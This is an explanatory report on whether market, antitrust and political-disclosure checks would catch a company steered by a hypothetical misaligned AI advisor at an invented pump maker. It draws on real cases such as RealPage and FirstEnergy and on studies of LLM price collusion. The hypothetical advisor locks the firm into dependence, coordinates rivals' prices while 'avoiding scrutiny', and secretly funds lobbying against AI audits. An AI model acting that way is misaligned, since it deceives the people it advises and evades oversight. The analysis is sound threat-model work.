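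FCLTGlobal, which promotes long-term investing, supports replacing quarterly reports with half-yearly ones because it believes the quarterly cycle distorts managers' decisions. Professional investors are less keen. In a CFA Institute survey described by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 62% of respondents opposed the change.

Britain dropped its quarterly reporting requirement in 2014, but about 91% of companies kept reporting quarterly through the end of 2015, according to the Cato Institute. A 2021 study by Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, cited by the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, found no significant increase in long-term investment among the companies that stopped.

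The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation also uses Stein's paper to argue that reporting frequency doesn't cause short-termism. That goes too far, because the model doesn't compare different frequencies, but it does suggest that a chief executive who cares about today's share price will still want to inflate profits if she reports them twice a year. Moving from quarterly to twice-yearly reports would make outsiders wait up to three months longer for some information. It would make almost no difference for a harm 30 years away, which wouldn't appear in either kind of report.

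### What a patient advisor could gain

Most of this research is about managers who are less patient than their shareholders. A misaligned AI advisor could be more patient than both, and could exploit that by offering them profits now in return for influence later.

Suppose strategy B saves Penhallow $20 million a year for ten years. After that, Penhallow can't leave the advisor and loses $20 million a year forever. At a discount rate of 8%, the savings are worth $134 million today and the losses only $116 million, so a shareholder who understood the whole plan would accept it. At 4%, the savings would be worth $162 million and the losses $338 million, so a more patient shareholder would refuse. An advisor that valued influence in 30 years as highly as influence today would need to offer the less patient shareholder very little now in exchange for influence over Penhallow later.

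Share prices, activists and short sellers can't correct this, because investors who use the 8% rate have no reason to object. The chief executive might accept even worse terms if she expected to leave before the losses began.

No one knows whether any current AI system has aims that span decades. Companies also replace their models often, so a model would gain from waiting only if its successors shared its aims or it could influence how people trained them. Patience isn't harmful in itself, since an aligned advisor that cared about the distant future might talk a chief executive out of cutting maintenance to meet a quarterly target.

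The little available evidence suggests impatience. So and Imas's models favoured cutting research and marketing when a bonus was at stake, and 80% of the executives Graham and his colleagues surveyed said they would make much the same cuts.

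## Have regulators caught companies that coordinated through pricing algorithms?

Several regulators have pursued companies that took pricing advice from software, though none is known to have stopped a company steered by its AI advisor. In the best-known cases, rivals bought the same program, which recommended prices to each of them. People still made the formal decision, as they would with an AI advisor. These cases are the closest real test of whether authorities notice when software coordinates companies' strategies.

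Software can coordinate prices in three ways. Companies can agree on prices and write code to carry out the agreement. They can give private data to one supplier that advises all of them. Or each company can run its own algorithm, which can learn to keep prices high without any contact between the companies. American law treats these very differently because section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main law against price-fixing, applies only if companies have made some kind of agreement.

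### An agreement carried out by code

David Topkins was an executive at a company that sold posters on Amazon's marketplace. In 2013 he and some competitors agreed to fix the prices of certain posters, and he wrote code that made his company's pricing software follow the agreement. In *United States v. Topkins* (2015), he agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine.

In a related British case, two poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's British site and used software to carry out the agreement. GB eye confessed to the competition authority and escaped a fine, while Trod had to pay £163,371. Many countries offer immunity to the first member of a cartel to confess. This gives each member a reason to report the others, but only if someone in the company knows that the agreement exists.

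### How RealPage came to advise rival landlords

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents for apartments. Its main products collected private data from landlords, including the rents tenants actually paid and how many apartments would soon be empty. These products estimated how demand would respond to a change in rent, factored in what nearby competitors charged, and recommended a price for each apartment. Landlords couldn't see any one rival's figures, but the recommendations drew on them.

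| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2004 | RealPage hires Jeffrey Roper to improve pricing software it bought from a landlord |
| About 2016 | Use of such software reaches "critical mass", according to a trade group |
| Late 2017 | The Justice Department lets RealPage buy its main competitor after a detailed review |
| October 2022 | Journalists at ProPublica publish an investigation |
| Late 2022 | Tenants begin to sue RealPage and large landlords |
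| August 2024 | The Justice Department and eight states sue RealPage |
| January 2025 | The governments add six property companies to the case |
| November 2025 | The Justice Department and RealPage agree to settle |
| May 2026 | A judge approves the federal settlement |
| October 2026 | A court approves payments to tenants, and another refuses to dismiss the states' case |

The government had two early chances to notice. In the 1980s Roper worked at Alaska Airlines, one of several airlines that used shared software to tell each other about planned fares. The Justice Department estimated that this cost passengers more than $1 billion between 1988 and 1992. Roper told ProPublica that he and the software's other creators hadn't understood the legal problem. The second chance was the 2017 merger, which doubled the number of apartments RealPage priced, from about 1.5 million to about 3 million.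 According to Bloomberg's *Thoma Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case* (2024), RealPage says the department studied its pricing products while reviewing the merger and didn't object.

Some people outside the Justice Department saw the problem before its prosecutors did. In 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, warned about rivals who all used one firm's algorithm. She suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob couldn't lawfully collect every competitor's secret pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, using an algorithm to do it was probably unlawful too. James Nelson, a retired bank examiner who moved to Seattle in 2018, looked into the city's high rents and repeatedly found RealPage's name.

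RealPage openly promised landlords on its website that they could beat the market by 3% to 7%, and in 2021 one of its executives said on video that he thought the software was driving rents up. Even so, six years passed between "critical mass" and the ProPublica article, and prosecutors took almost two more years to sue. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster (2024) point out that the Justice Department had first spent more than a year commenting on other people's lawsuits.

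### The evidence and the penalties

The federal case relied heavily on what people had written and said. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Algorithmic Pricing Scheme* quotes an executive who explained that competitors' data could turn a $10 increase into a $50 one. A landlord wrote that the product's use of other subscribers' data was "classic price fixing".

The department also had to show that the software influenced decisions. Former employees told ProPublica that landlords accepted as many as 90% of its recommendations, while RealPage later said the figure was below 50%. The software could accept recommendations automatically, and RealPage's pricing advisers monitored whether landlords complied. An advisor that never makes the final decision can similarly influence it if rejecting its advice takes more effort than accepting it.

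Under the settlement, RealPage generally can't use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. It can train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. It must also let landlords reject its recommendations freely and accept an outside monitor for three years (U.S. Department of Justice, *Competitive Impact Statement*, 2025). RealPage paid no financial penalty (Real Estate News, *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit*, 2025). A judge approved the settlement six months later (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026).

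The states are still suing RealPage after a judge rejected its attempt to end their case (Nguyen, 2026, *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield*). LivCor, a landlord owned by the investment firm Blackstone, has agreed to pay nine states $7 million, and two landlords have settled with the District of Columbia for $9.3 million. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that the judge in the District's case cancelled the March 2027 trial date.

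Private lawsuits have cost the companies far more. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) describes settlements that cover about seven years of leases. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing.

These payments are hard to compare with the harm. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated that coordination through pricing software added about $25 a month to the rent of each of 4.2 million American apartments, or $1.26 billion a year. If that overcharge had lasted for all seven years, $360 million would be about 4% of the total. The estimate covers more than one supplier, and their study found that the software made rents more responsive to demand, so some of its effect was ordinary efficiency. But unless the estimate is far too high, the payments were too small to make such conduct unprofitable under the penalty calculation given earlier,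 even with a high chance of detection.

### Agri Stats

The meat industry had a similar arrangement for longer. Agri Stats, an Indiana company, took figures on prices, output and costs directly from meat processors' accounting systems. It sent the processors detailed reports that it refused to sell to restaurants and grocery stores. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Agri Stats to End Exchange of Competitively Sensitive Information*, processors used the reports to find opportunities to raise prices.

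Private plaintiffs sued Agri Stats long before the federal government did. Martin (2026), in *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms*, quotes a lawyer for chicken buyers who had been fighting the case for ten years. The Justice Department sued in September 2023 and proposed a settlement in May 2026, just before the trial. The settlement would require Agri Stats to stop sharing sales reports and figures on individual companies, and to offer most of its remaining data to buyers too. In *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026), the American Economic Liberties Project called the settlement a slap on the wrist after two decades of higher prices.

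Giving buyers the data may not solve the problem. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that concrete companies charged individual customers, hoping to encourage competition. Prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, probably because each company could see when a rival offered a discount.

### Yardi and the hotels

Other cases depended on what data the software used. Yardi, a competitor of RealPage, also sells software that recommends rents. In December 2024 a federal judge in Seattle let tenants' claims against Yardi and several landlords go ahead, and said the strictest rule against price-fixing would apply. In a separate case, experts examined Yardi's code, and in 2025 a California state court ruled for the company because the software didn't use other clients' confidential data to recommend rents.

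Lawsuits by hotel guests have been less successful. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests accused hotels on the Las Vegas Strip of inflating prices by using the same software. A federal appeals court ruled against them in August 2025. The hotels hadn't pooled confidential information through the software, and each could ignore the software's recommendations. A judge in New Jersey had dismissed a similar case about Atlantic City's casino hotels in September 2024, and the guests appealed.

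Clifford Chance's *DOJ and Eight State Attorneys General File Civil Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2024) explains that separate contracts with one supplier usually aren't enough to prove that its customers agreed with each other. If rival companies ask the same general-purpose AI model for pricing advice and tell it nothing confidential about each other, their position looks more like the Las Vegas hotels' than the RealPage landlords'.

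### New laws in California and New York

California tried to make such cases easier to bring. Since January 2026, its law AB 325 has banned the use of a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. The term covers any method used by two or more companies that relies on competitors' data to influence prices, even if the data are public. The law also bans companies from coercing others into adopting the algorithm's recommendation. People who sue under California's antitrust law no longer have to include facts in their complaint that tend to rule out independent decisions. A companion law, SB 763, raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million.

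New York went further, but only for housing. Its law, which took effect in December 2025, was the first statewide ban on setting rents with pricing algorithms that coordinate landlords. RealPage sued, arguing that the law violates the constitutional right to free speech by restricting lawful advice (Foley & Lardner, 2025). Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement because RealPage was "marginally" likely to win on that point. In October 2026, New York asked the judge to withdraw the order, which covers only part of the law.

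If RealPage's argument succeeds, a state that wanted to restrict an AI advisor's recommendations might face the same objection, because those recommendations also consist of words and numbers.

### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Rivals can keep prices high without an agreement by responding to one another's prices, which economists call tacit collusion. Suppose two petrol stations each earn $60,000 a month at high prices. If one undercuts the other, it earns $100,000 a month until its rival responds, and then a three-month price war reduces each station's earnings to $30,000 a month. If the rival takes three months to respond, the first station gains $120,000 by undercutting and loses $90,000 in the war, so undercutting is profitable. If the rival's software responds within an hour, the gain is only about $55, far less than the loss. Fast algorithms could therefore make tacit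 collusion much easier.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple algorithms would discover this themselves. Two simulated companies each chose one of 15 prices again and again. Each company's algorithm kept a score for every price it might charge, given the prices both had charged in the previous round. After each round it updated the score for the price it had just used:

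new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × (profit this round + *δ* × best score available next round)

Here *α* is how quickly the algorithm learns, and *δ* is the weight it gives to the future. The algorithms couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude. The economists measured the result with

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under full competition and 1 if the companies together earn as much as a monopolist. With two companies, Δ was about 85% in the main experiment. With three it was 64%, and with four 56%.

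The economists then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price too, and over the next few rounds both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels. The algorithms had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels deter their members from doing it.

But the algorithms needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take 97 years for a company that changed its prices every hour. Companies could train their algorithms in simulations first, though the real competitor might behave differently from the simulated one. Other researchers suspect that some of these high prices result from algorithms that stop experimenting too soon, rather than from real collusion.

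Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, which have to report every price change to the authorities. Pricing software became widely available in 2017, but the economists didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations that suddenly began changing prices more often, by different amounts or in quicker response to rivals. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing from adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins rose by more than a quarter if both adopted it, but not if only one did. The increase took about a year to appear, which suggests that the algorithms were learning. The method could have misclassified some stations, and stations that bought the software may have changed in other ways too.

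Language models need less time. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer let agents built on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market similar to Calvano's. Each agent saw past prices and profits and wrote notes to itself. Within 300 rounds, two agents told to maximise long-run profit were charging well above the competitive price. Prices were lower, though still above that level, when the instructions added that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Agents without that addition also expressed more concern about price wars in their notes. An executive could therefore encourage tacit collusion with an innocent-looking instruction.

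Newer experiments have found similar behaviour. Telling the reasoning agents described earlier to avoid collusion lowered their average price by only eight cents. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that prices can stay high even when neither algorithm can punish the other, in which case a regulator who searched the code for threats would find none.

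### Why tacit collusion is usually legal

In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled for four American phone companies that had all raised the price of text messages while their costs fell. A T-Mobile executive had called his own company's increase "colusive" in an email, but the court ruled for the companies because he hadn't said that they had agreed on anything, and tacit collusion isn't illegal.

The usual defence of this rule is that judges would have no good way to enforce the alternative. A petrol station that can see a rival's prices across the road can't set a sensible price without thinking about what the rival will do. A judge could order the station to ignore its rival, an order it would find almost impossible to obey, or decide what petrol should cost, which courts do badly. Richard Posner, the judge who wrote the 2015 opinion, had argued in 1969 that the law should treat tacit collusion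 as an agreement.

Algorithms weaken this defence a little. A court can't order a manager to forget what a competitor charges, but it could order a company to remove competitors' prices from its software. It could also test the software thousands of times to see how it responds to a price cut. So far the law hasn't changed to allow this. Even California's new law doesn't cover two companies that run separate algorithms without an agreement, so a regulator could detect their collusion and measure its cost but have no case against them.

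### How many cases go unnoticed

The Securities and Exchange Commission brought about 30% fewer cases against listed companies and their subsidiaries in the year to September 2025 than in the year before, according to Cornerstone Research, a consultancy. In July 2025 the Justice Department began offering people who report antitrust crimes between 15% and 30% of the resulting criminal fines. It paid its first reward, of $1 million, in January 2026. Less enforcement reduces the chance of getting caught, but rewards for informants should raise it, and it's too early to measure the combined effect.

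Bryant and Eckard (1991) estimated that an American price-fixing conspiracy had at most a 13% to 17% chance of getting caught in any given year. At 15%, about 44% of conspiracies would go undetected for five years. The study covered only conspiracies that prosecutors had caught, so the real chance may have been lower. Unlike human price-fixers, independent algorithms also don't have to communicate with each other.

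### If Penhallow and its rival shared an advisor

Suppose Penhallow and its largest rival both ask the same AI model about prices. It advises each to follow the other's increases and avoid a price war. Neither company shares confidential data, and both chief executives think the advice is sensible. Customers would notice that pumps cost more but might blame the price of steel.

Investigators of RealPage could start with its advertisements and client list. An advisor trying to avoid scrutiny would leave fewer clues, and a supplier of general-purpose AI doesn't market it as a way to raise the price of pumps. If investigators obtained the two chief executives' chats, they might find almost identical advice. That would be strong evidence of how prices rose, but it wouldn't show that the companies had agreed on anything.

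High prices would also weaken competition as a check on the advisor's other plans. If Penhallow's profit on each pump rose from $100 to $150, the advisor could waste $50 a pump without making the company look less profitable than before, so shareholders would have little reason to complain.

Competition regulators would examine strategy A directly, because American companies must notify the government before an acquisition as large as $1.2 billion. But they would be checking whether the merger would reduce competition, and a pump maker doesn't compete with a factory-monitoring software company. The regulators would probably approve the deal within weeks, no matter how much Penhallow was overpaying.

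## Who examines corporate lobbying and political spending?

Competition regulators could do little about strategy C, Penhallow's donation to a campaign against independent audits of AI systems. American courts have held since the 1960s that rivals may lobby the government together, even to gain an advantage over other companies. Anyone else who wanted to object would first have to find out about the donation, and whether they could would depend on how Penhallow routed the money.

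### What outsiders can see

An American company can't give its own money to candidates for Congress or the presidency. It can run a political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary donations from employees and passes them to candidates. Since 2010 it has also been able to give unlimited sums to a super PAC, which campaigns for or against candidates without coordinating with them. The table shows the main federal disclosure rules for these and the other routes. States have their own rules.

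| Route | What the public can learn | Who receives the report | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered lobbying | Total spending, the bills and issues, and which chambers or agencies the lobbyists contacted | Congress | 20 days after each quarter |
| PACs and super PACs | Donors who give more than $200, and spending on each race | Federal Election Commission | Monthly or quarterly in election years; within 24 or 48 hours for a super PAC's large campaign spending |
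| Trade association | The association's own lobbying, but usually not what each member paid | Congress | 20 days after each quarter |
| Nonprofit advocacy group | Its yearly income and spending, but usually not its donors | Internal Revenue Service | Up to almost 11 months after the end of its financial year |
| Comment letter on a proposed rule | The letter and the name of whoever signed it | The agency proposing the rule | Usually within days or weeks |

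Lobbying reports leave out a lot. A company has to list the bills it lobbied on, but not which side it took or which lawmakers it spoke to. Advertisements urging the public to oppose a rule don't count as lobbying under the federal disclosure law. A trade association generally has to name a member only if that member pays more than $5,000 in a quarter and takes an active part in directing the lobbying. If Penhallow gave its association $250,000 and left the campaign to the association's staff, its name probably wouldn't appear in any public filing.

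The European Union discloses more about lobbyists' meetings but is slower to disclose their spending. Lobbyists must join its Transparency Register before meeting a European commissioner, and commissioners and senior officials publish their meetings with lobbyists within two weeks. The register also lists the proposals each company tries to influence. But companies update their spending only once a year and give it as a range, and the main penalty for breaking the rules is losing access.

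### Why few outsiders would object

The $250,000 donation is too small to concern Penhallow's auditor, and a short seller couldn't profit from revealing it. Other pump makers would face the same audit costs as Penhallow and may belong to the same association, so they might well be paying for the campaign too.

Shareholders may even benefit from lobbying. Borisov, Goldman and Gupta (2016), in *The Corporate Value of (Corrupt) Lobbying*, tested whether investors believe that lobbying makes companies more valuable. On 3 January 2006 Jack Abramoff, a prominent Washington lobbyist, pleaded guilty to bribing officials, and politicians suddenly became wary of lobbyists. For every extra $100,000 a company had spent on lobbying over the previous three years, it lost about $1.2 million in value, which suggests that investors had thought lobbying was useful.

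The 12 to 1 ratio probably doesn't hold for large budgets. In the 2014 version of the study, Borisov and colleagues reported that an extra $6.8 million of average lobbying spending was associated with a loss of about $49 million, or roughly 7 to 1. All the companies faced the same news on the same day, so stocks in industries that lobby heavily could have fallen for some other reason. The economists checked the same date in other years and found no similar pattern.

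The losses were larger at companies that the SEC had recently charged with misconduct and at those without a strong code of ethics. Investors may therefore have valued some lobbying because it was corrupt. They also had to hear about a scandal before they responded. The shares of companies that lobbied showed no clear reaction when the FBI raided another lobbying firm, the PMA Group, in November 2008, but fell when the national press reported the raid three months later.

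Borisov and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Kang, which estimated that lobbying by energy companies earned average returns of 102% to 113%. Kang found that the lobbying barely changed a policy's chance of becoming law, but policies can be worth so much that a tiny change is enough to produce these returns. Suppose the audit rule would cost Penhallow $50 million over the years, and its $250,000 donation lowers the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point. The donation then saves Penhallow $500,000 on average, a return of 100%.

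Other studies have found the opposite. *How Does Lobbying Regulation Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* (2020) lists several that link political activity to lower company value and several that link it to higher value. Its own results are closer to those of Borisov and colleagues. It found that when Congress passed a stricter lobbying law in 2007, the fall in companies' share prices depended on how much they lobbied relative to their assets. One possible reason for the negative findings is that some managers spend shareholders' money on their own political causes. Shareholders would have a reason to stop that waste, but the same reason might not apply to strategy C, which could be excellent value for money.

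### Shareholders who ask for disclosure

No federal rule requires listed companies to disclose their political spending to shareholders, and since 2015 Congress has repeatedly barred the SEC from finalising one. Many companies disclose some of it voluntarily. The Center for Political Accountability (CPA), a nonprofit that campaigns for disclosure, grades companies each year in the CPA-Zicklin Index. In 2025, 112 S&P 500 companies scored at least 90%, up from 103 a year earlier (Carroll, Pahlic and Freed, 2025, *2025 CPA-Zicklin Index Finds Strong Corporate Support for Robust Political Disclosure*).

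Disclosure and board oversight have also increased over the longer term. Carroll, Pahlic and Freed (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season*, count 391 S&P 500 companies that disclosed or banned at least one type of political spending in 2025, compared with 243 in 2015. Boards oversaw such spending at 328 of them, up from 214. This is a low standard, though, because a company can meet it without disclosing anything about its trade associations. Penhallow would probably be too small for the S&P 500. Morrison (2025), in *Benchmarking Corporate Political Spending Practices & Disclosure*, notes that the index also covers 489 companies outside the S&P 500, whose practices differ significantly from those of the larger companies and have changed little since 2024.

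Shareholders can push for more by putting a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. Companies used to ask the SEC's staff to confirm that they could leave a proposal off the ballot. In February 2025 the staff made it easier to exclude proposals on social issues that weren't significant to the company's own business. That November the staff stopped reviewing most of these requests for the 2026 season, which left companies to decide for themselves and risk a lawsuit.

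Few companies took advantage of this. The CPA's allies filed its disclosure proposal at 29 companies in 2026, and six excluded it without the SEC's approval. One of the six was sued and agreed to adopt part of the proposal. Ten companies agreed to adopt some or all of it. At the 12 companies that held a vote, average support was 31.7%, down more than a fifth from 41% in 2025. Carroll and colleagues, who work for the CPA, call this stable compared with support for other environmental and social proposals.

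Directors can usually ignore such a vote even if the proposal wins, so the ten agreements probably achieved more than the 12 votes. But the proposal concerns election spending, so Penhallow could adopt it in full and never mention a campaign against a regulation.

### FirstEnergy and the speaker of the Ohio House

Much larger sums can also stay hidden. FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Akron, Ohio, wanted the state to rescue two struggling nuclear plants owned by a subsidiary. In the *FirstEnergy deferred prosecution agreement* (2021) with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, the company later admitted what it had done.

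In January 2017 FirstEnergy executives flew to the presidential inauguration on the company's jet with Larry Householder, a member of the Ohio House of Representatives. Within weeks, a nonprofit called Generation Now was operating for his benefit. FirstEnergy and its subsidiary paid Generation Now more than $59 million between 2017 and March 2020. The executives also set up a second nonprofit, Partners for Progress, which passed on about $15 million. They incorporated it in Delaware because the law there made it harder to learn who was behind it. Two of its three directors were FirstEnergy lobbyists.

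Householder used the money to get his allies elected in 2018, and they helped make him speaker in January 2019. That July the state passed House Bill 6, which Power Magazine says was worth about $150 million a year to the two plants from 2021 to 2027. When opponents tried to put a repeal to the voters, the conspirators spent $38 million on a dirty-tricks campaign to stop them, according to ABC News' *Utility will pay $20 million to avoid prosecution in Ohio bribery scheme*. FirstEnergy also paid $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo shortly before he became the state's chief utility regulator.

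Federal agents arrested Householder and four others in July 2020, more than three years after the first payments and a year after the bill became law. The FBI exposed the scheme with help from an informant who worked on the repeal campaign. News 5 Cleveland's *Federal appeals court upholds conviction of Householder in public corruption case* reports that the lobbyist Matt Borges had tried to bribe the informant with $15,000. FirstEnergy's shares fell by about a third in two days, so investors evidently hadn't priced in the scandal.

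Householder is serving 20 years in prison, and the Sixth Circuit upheld his conviction in *United States v. Householder*. Ohio repealed the nuclear subsidies in 2021. FirstEnergy agreed to pay $230 million and to publish its future contributions to nonprofits of this kind, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio. The company had fired its chief executive, Chuck Jones, and its top lobbyist, Michael Dowling, in October 2020. Their state trial ended without a verdict in March 2026, and prosecutors brought new charges that June (ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme*, 2026).

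The evidence about secrecy applies to Penhallow, because any company can use the same kinds of nonprofit. The evidence about punishment mostly doesn't apply, because prosecutors could charge FirstEnergy with buying specific official acts, while Penhallow would be paying for an argument, which is legal. The FBI's informant had a bribe to report, and nobody at Penhallow's trade association would have anything like that.

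### AI money in the 2026 midterms

People who want the audit rule can also spend money on politics. In the American elections of November 2026, groups that wanted more regulation of AI campaigned against groups that wanted less. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). The largest industry network, Leading the Future, favours light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife jointly gave another $25 million.

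Its main opponent, the Public First network, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. The network's central nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by June, according to its organisers (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). It has the same legal form as the nonprofits in the FirstEnergy case, so the side that favours AI safety can also keep its donors private.

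The day after the election, Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for the newsletter Transformer, that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups had won big. Hashim expected members of Congress to fear the industry's money less as a result, and thought a strong AI law had become much more likely.

It is harder to say how much of this the pro-safety money achieved. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), which uses a tracker with a slightly lower total, found that pro-safety and populist groups had outspent the industry by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage counts. But Democrats won by a landslide, and most of the Republicans Public First supported also lost. In June, Public First had spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI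 safety law, in a Democratic primary in the state, and he lost. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) notes that the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

A group's win rate can also mislead, because the group can raise it by backing candidates who are certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't*, shows how this worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network. Fairshake claimed victory in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, it won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

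Hashim doubted that AI had decided many votes outside some local contests. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Both could be right, since many of those voters might have chosen the same party anyway. The local results are clearer, because voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In South Carolina's Senate race, the Democrat Annie Andrews nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won, although AI groups spent $4.8 million against her. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Leading the Future had more than $20 million left after the election and says it will be back in 2028.

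### Who might defeat Penhallow's campaign

Elections, journalists and opposing lobbies have one big advantage over the other outside checks because they can defeat strategy C without knowing that Penhallow is involved. A pro-safety group only has to persuade officials that the audits are worth having. If officials drop the rule and people are harmed, voters can punish those officials later, though voters will rarely hear of the donors.

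Penhallow's advisor would have trouble opposing AI audits now, because the public is paying attention and supporters of audits are well funded. Most regulations attract much less interest. If the advisor instead opposed a rule on how long companies must keep records of their conversations with AI systems, a trade association might send the agency a few comment letters that nobody else responds to. No candidate would campaign on the issue, and few reporters would investigate $250,000 from a pump maker.

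If 200 companies used the same advisor and each gave $250,000, the campaign would still have $50 million, nearly twice the AI industry groups' midterm spending in Gage's figures. Each chief executive might sincerely think the rule was a nuisance. A researcher could notice that the companies' public comment letters all made the same argument, but the resemblance would look normal because trade associations often write model letters for their members to sign.

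## What scrutiny do private companies escape?

The share prices, quarterly reports and shareholder proposals described so far are those of listed companies, whose shares anyone can buy on a stock exchange. Most companies are private, and some are very large. Suppose a private equity firm, which buys whole companies with investors' money and a lot of debt, pays $10 billion for Penhallow and takes it off the exchange. The chief executive keeps her job and her AI advisor.

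| | Listed Penhallow | Private Penhallow |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Changes every trading day | Known only when someone buys or invests; the owner estimates it in between |
| Accounts | Public every quarter | In the United States, usually go only to owners, lenders and tax authorities |
| Short sellers | Can bet against the shares | Have no shares to borrow |
| Analysts | Publish profit forecasts | Rarely cover the company |
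| Hostile takeover | Possible | Impossible, because nobody can buy the company unless its owner agrees |

Private companies still face several outside checks. Lenders read their accounts, and investors with board seats can question the chief executive. Tax authorities, safety inspectors and competition regulators still have authority over them. Customers and employees can complain or leave, and anyone with a legal claim can sue. Private companies also can't lawfully deceive their investors, which is why prosecutors could charge the founder of Nate, the shopping app.

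Some countries require more disclosure. In the United Kingdom, nearly every limited company must file yearly accounts that anyone can read for free, although small companies can leave out their profits. A private company has nine months after its financial year ends to file, so the figures are often old by the time they appear. An American private company generally must start reporting to the SEC if it has more than $10 million in assets and at least 2,000 shareholders of record, but Penhallow now has only one shareholder.

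### Fewer listed companies, more private money

The number of listed American companies fell from a peak of 8,000 in 1996 to 3,900 in 2025, according to The Economist's *Giga-IPOs are a symptom of public markets’ giga-problem* (2026). About 400 companies a year joined the stock market in the 1990s, compared with 115 a year in the past decade. Sequoia Financial, a wealth manager, puts the current number of listed companies at 5,492, but its peak figure is also higher. Regulatory costs explained only 7.3% of the decline in new listings, according to Columbia Business School research reported by The Daily Upside, though executives often blame them.

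Private investors have meanwhile become a much larger source of money. Fortune (2025) reports a Bank of America estimate that private capital, including property and infrastructure, totalled $22 trillion in 2024, more than double the 2012 figure. Wealth and Society (2026) reports a narrower estimate, in which North American funds held $5.4 trillion of private assets at the end of 2025, just over half the world total. Private credit, or loans that investment funds make directly to companies, totalled about $2.3 trillion in 2025. The research firm Preqin expects it to nearly double by 2030, according to S&P Global's *Private credit gains ground among top private equity managers* (2025).

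The loss of scrutiny is smaller than the fall in listings suggests. Many companies left the stock market because another listed company bought them, so investors still see their results, though only combined with the buyer's.

### Why a private owner might watch more closely

In 1989 the economist Michael Jensen argued that a few owners with a lot at stake monitor managers more closely than thousands of scattered shareholders do. According to ProMarket, he thought the listed company had outlived its usefulness in many industries.

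Strategy A, the overpriced software acquisition, shows why he might be right. An owner with all the shares would save the full $400 million, compared with $20 million for an activist, and could stop the deal with a phone call. If the owner is a fund, most of that money belongs to its investors, but its managers typically keep about a fifth of the profits, so they could still gain up to $80 million.

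Debt adds its own pressure. If the new owner borrowed $4 billion of the purchase price at 9%, Penhallow would owe $360 million a year in interest, out of the $500 million it earns before interest and tax. It couldn't save up $1.2 billion to buy a software company, so the chief executive would have to ask the owner or the lenders for the money, and they would want to know what they were paying for.

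Private equity firms also replace chief executives more quickly than the boards of large listed companies, which dismiss only a few percent a year. Kaplan and Strömberg (2009) cite a study in which a third of the chief executives lost their jobs within 100 days of a buyout, and two-thirds within four years.

Jensen's prediction looked wrong within a few years. The market for the risky bonds that paid for buyouts crashed, many of the bought-out companies went bankrupt, and buyouts of listed companies almost stopped in the early 1990s. These buyouts returned on a larger scale in the 2000s.

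Lenders monitor a company more narrowly than owners do. A private credit fund may hold most of a company's loan, so it has good reason to study the accounts every month, and its contract may let it demand repayment if debt grows too large relative to profit. Strategy B, the move onto systems that only the advisor can run, raises profit, so it would make that limit easier to meet. Lenders can also miss problems they care about. First Brands, a private American maker of car parts, collapsed in September 2025 owing more than $10 billion, and its lenders then began asking whether it had borrowed against the same invoices twice.

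### What happened in nursing homes

An owner who watches profits closely may push a company to harm other people. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, looked for such harm in American nursing homes. They studied about 12,400 for-profit homes from 2000 to 2017, including 1,674 that private equity firms bought. They followed 4.2 million patients on short stays paid for by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, and counted deaths during the stay or in the 90 days after it.

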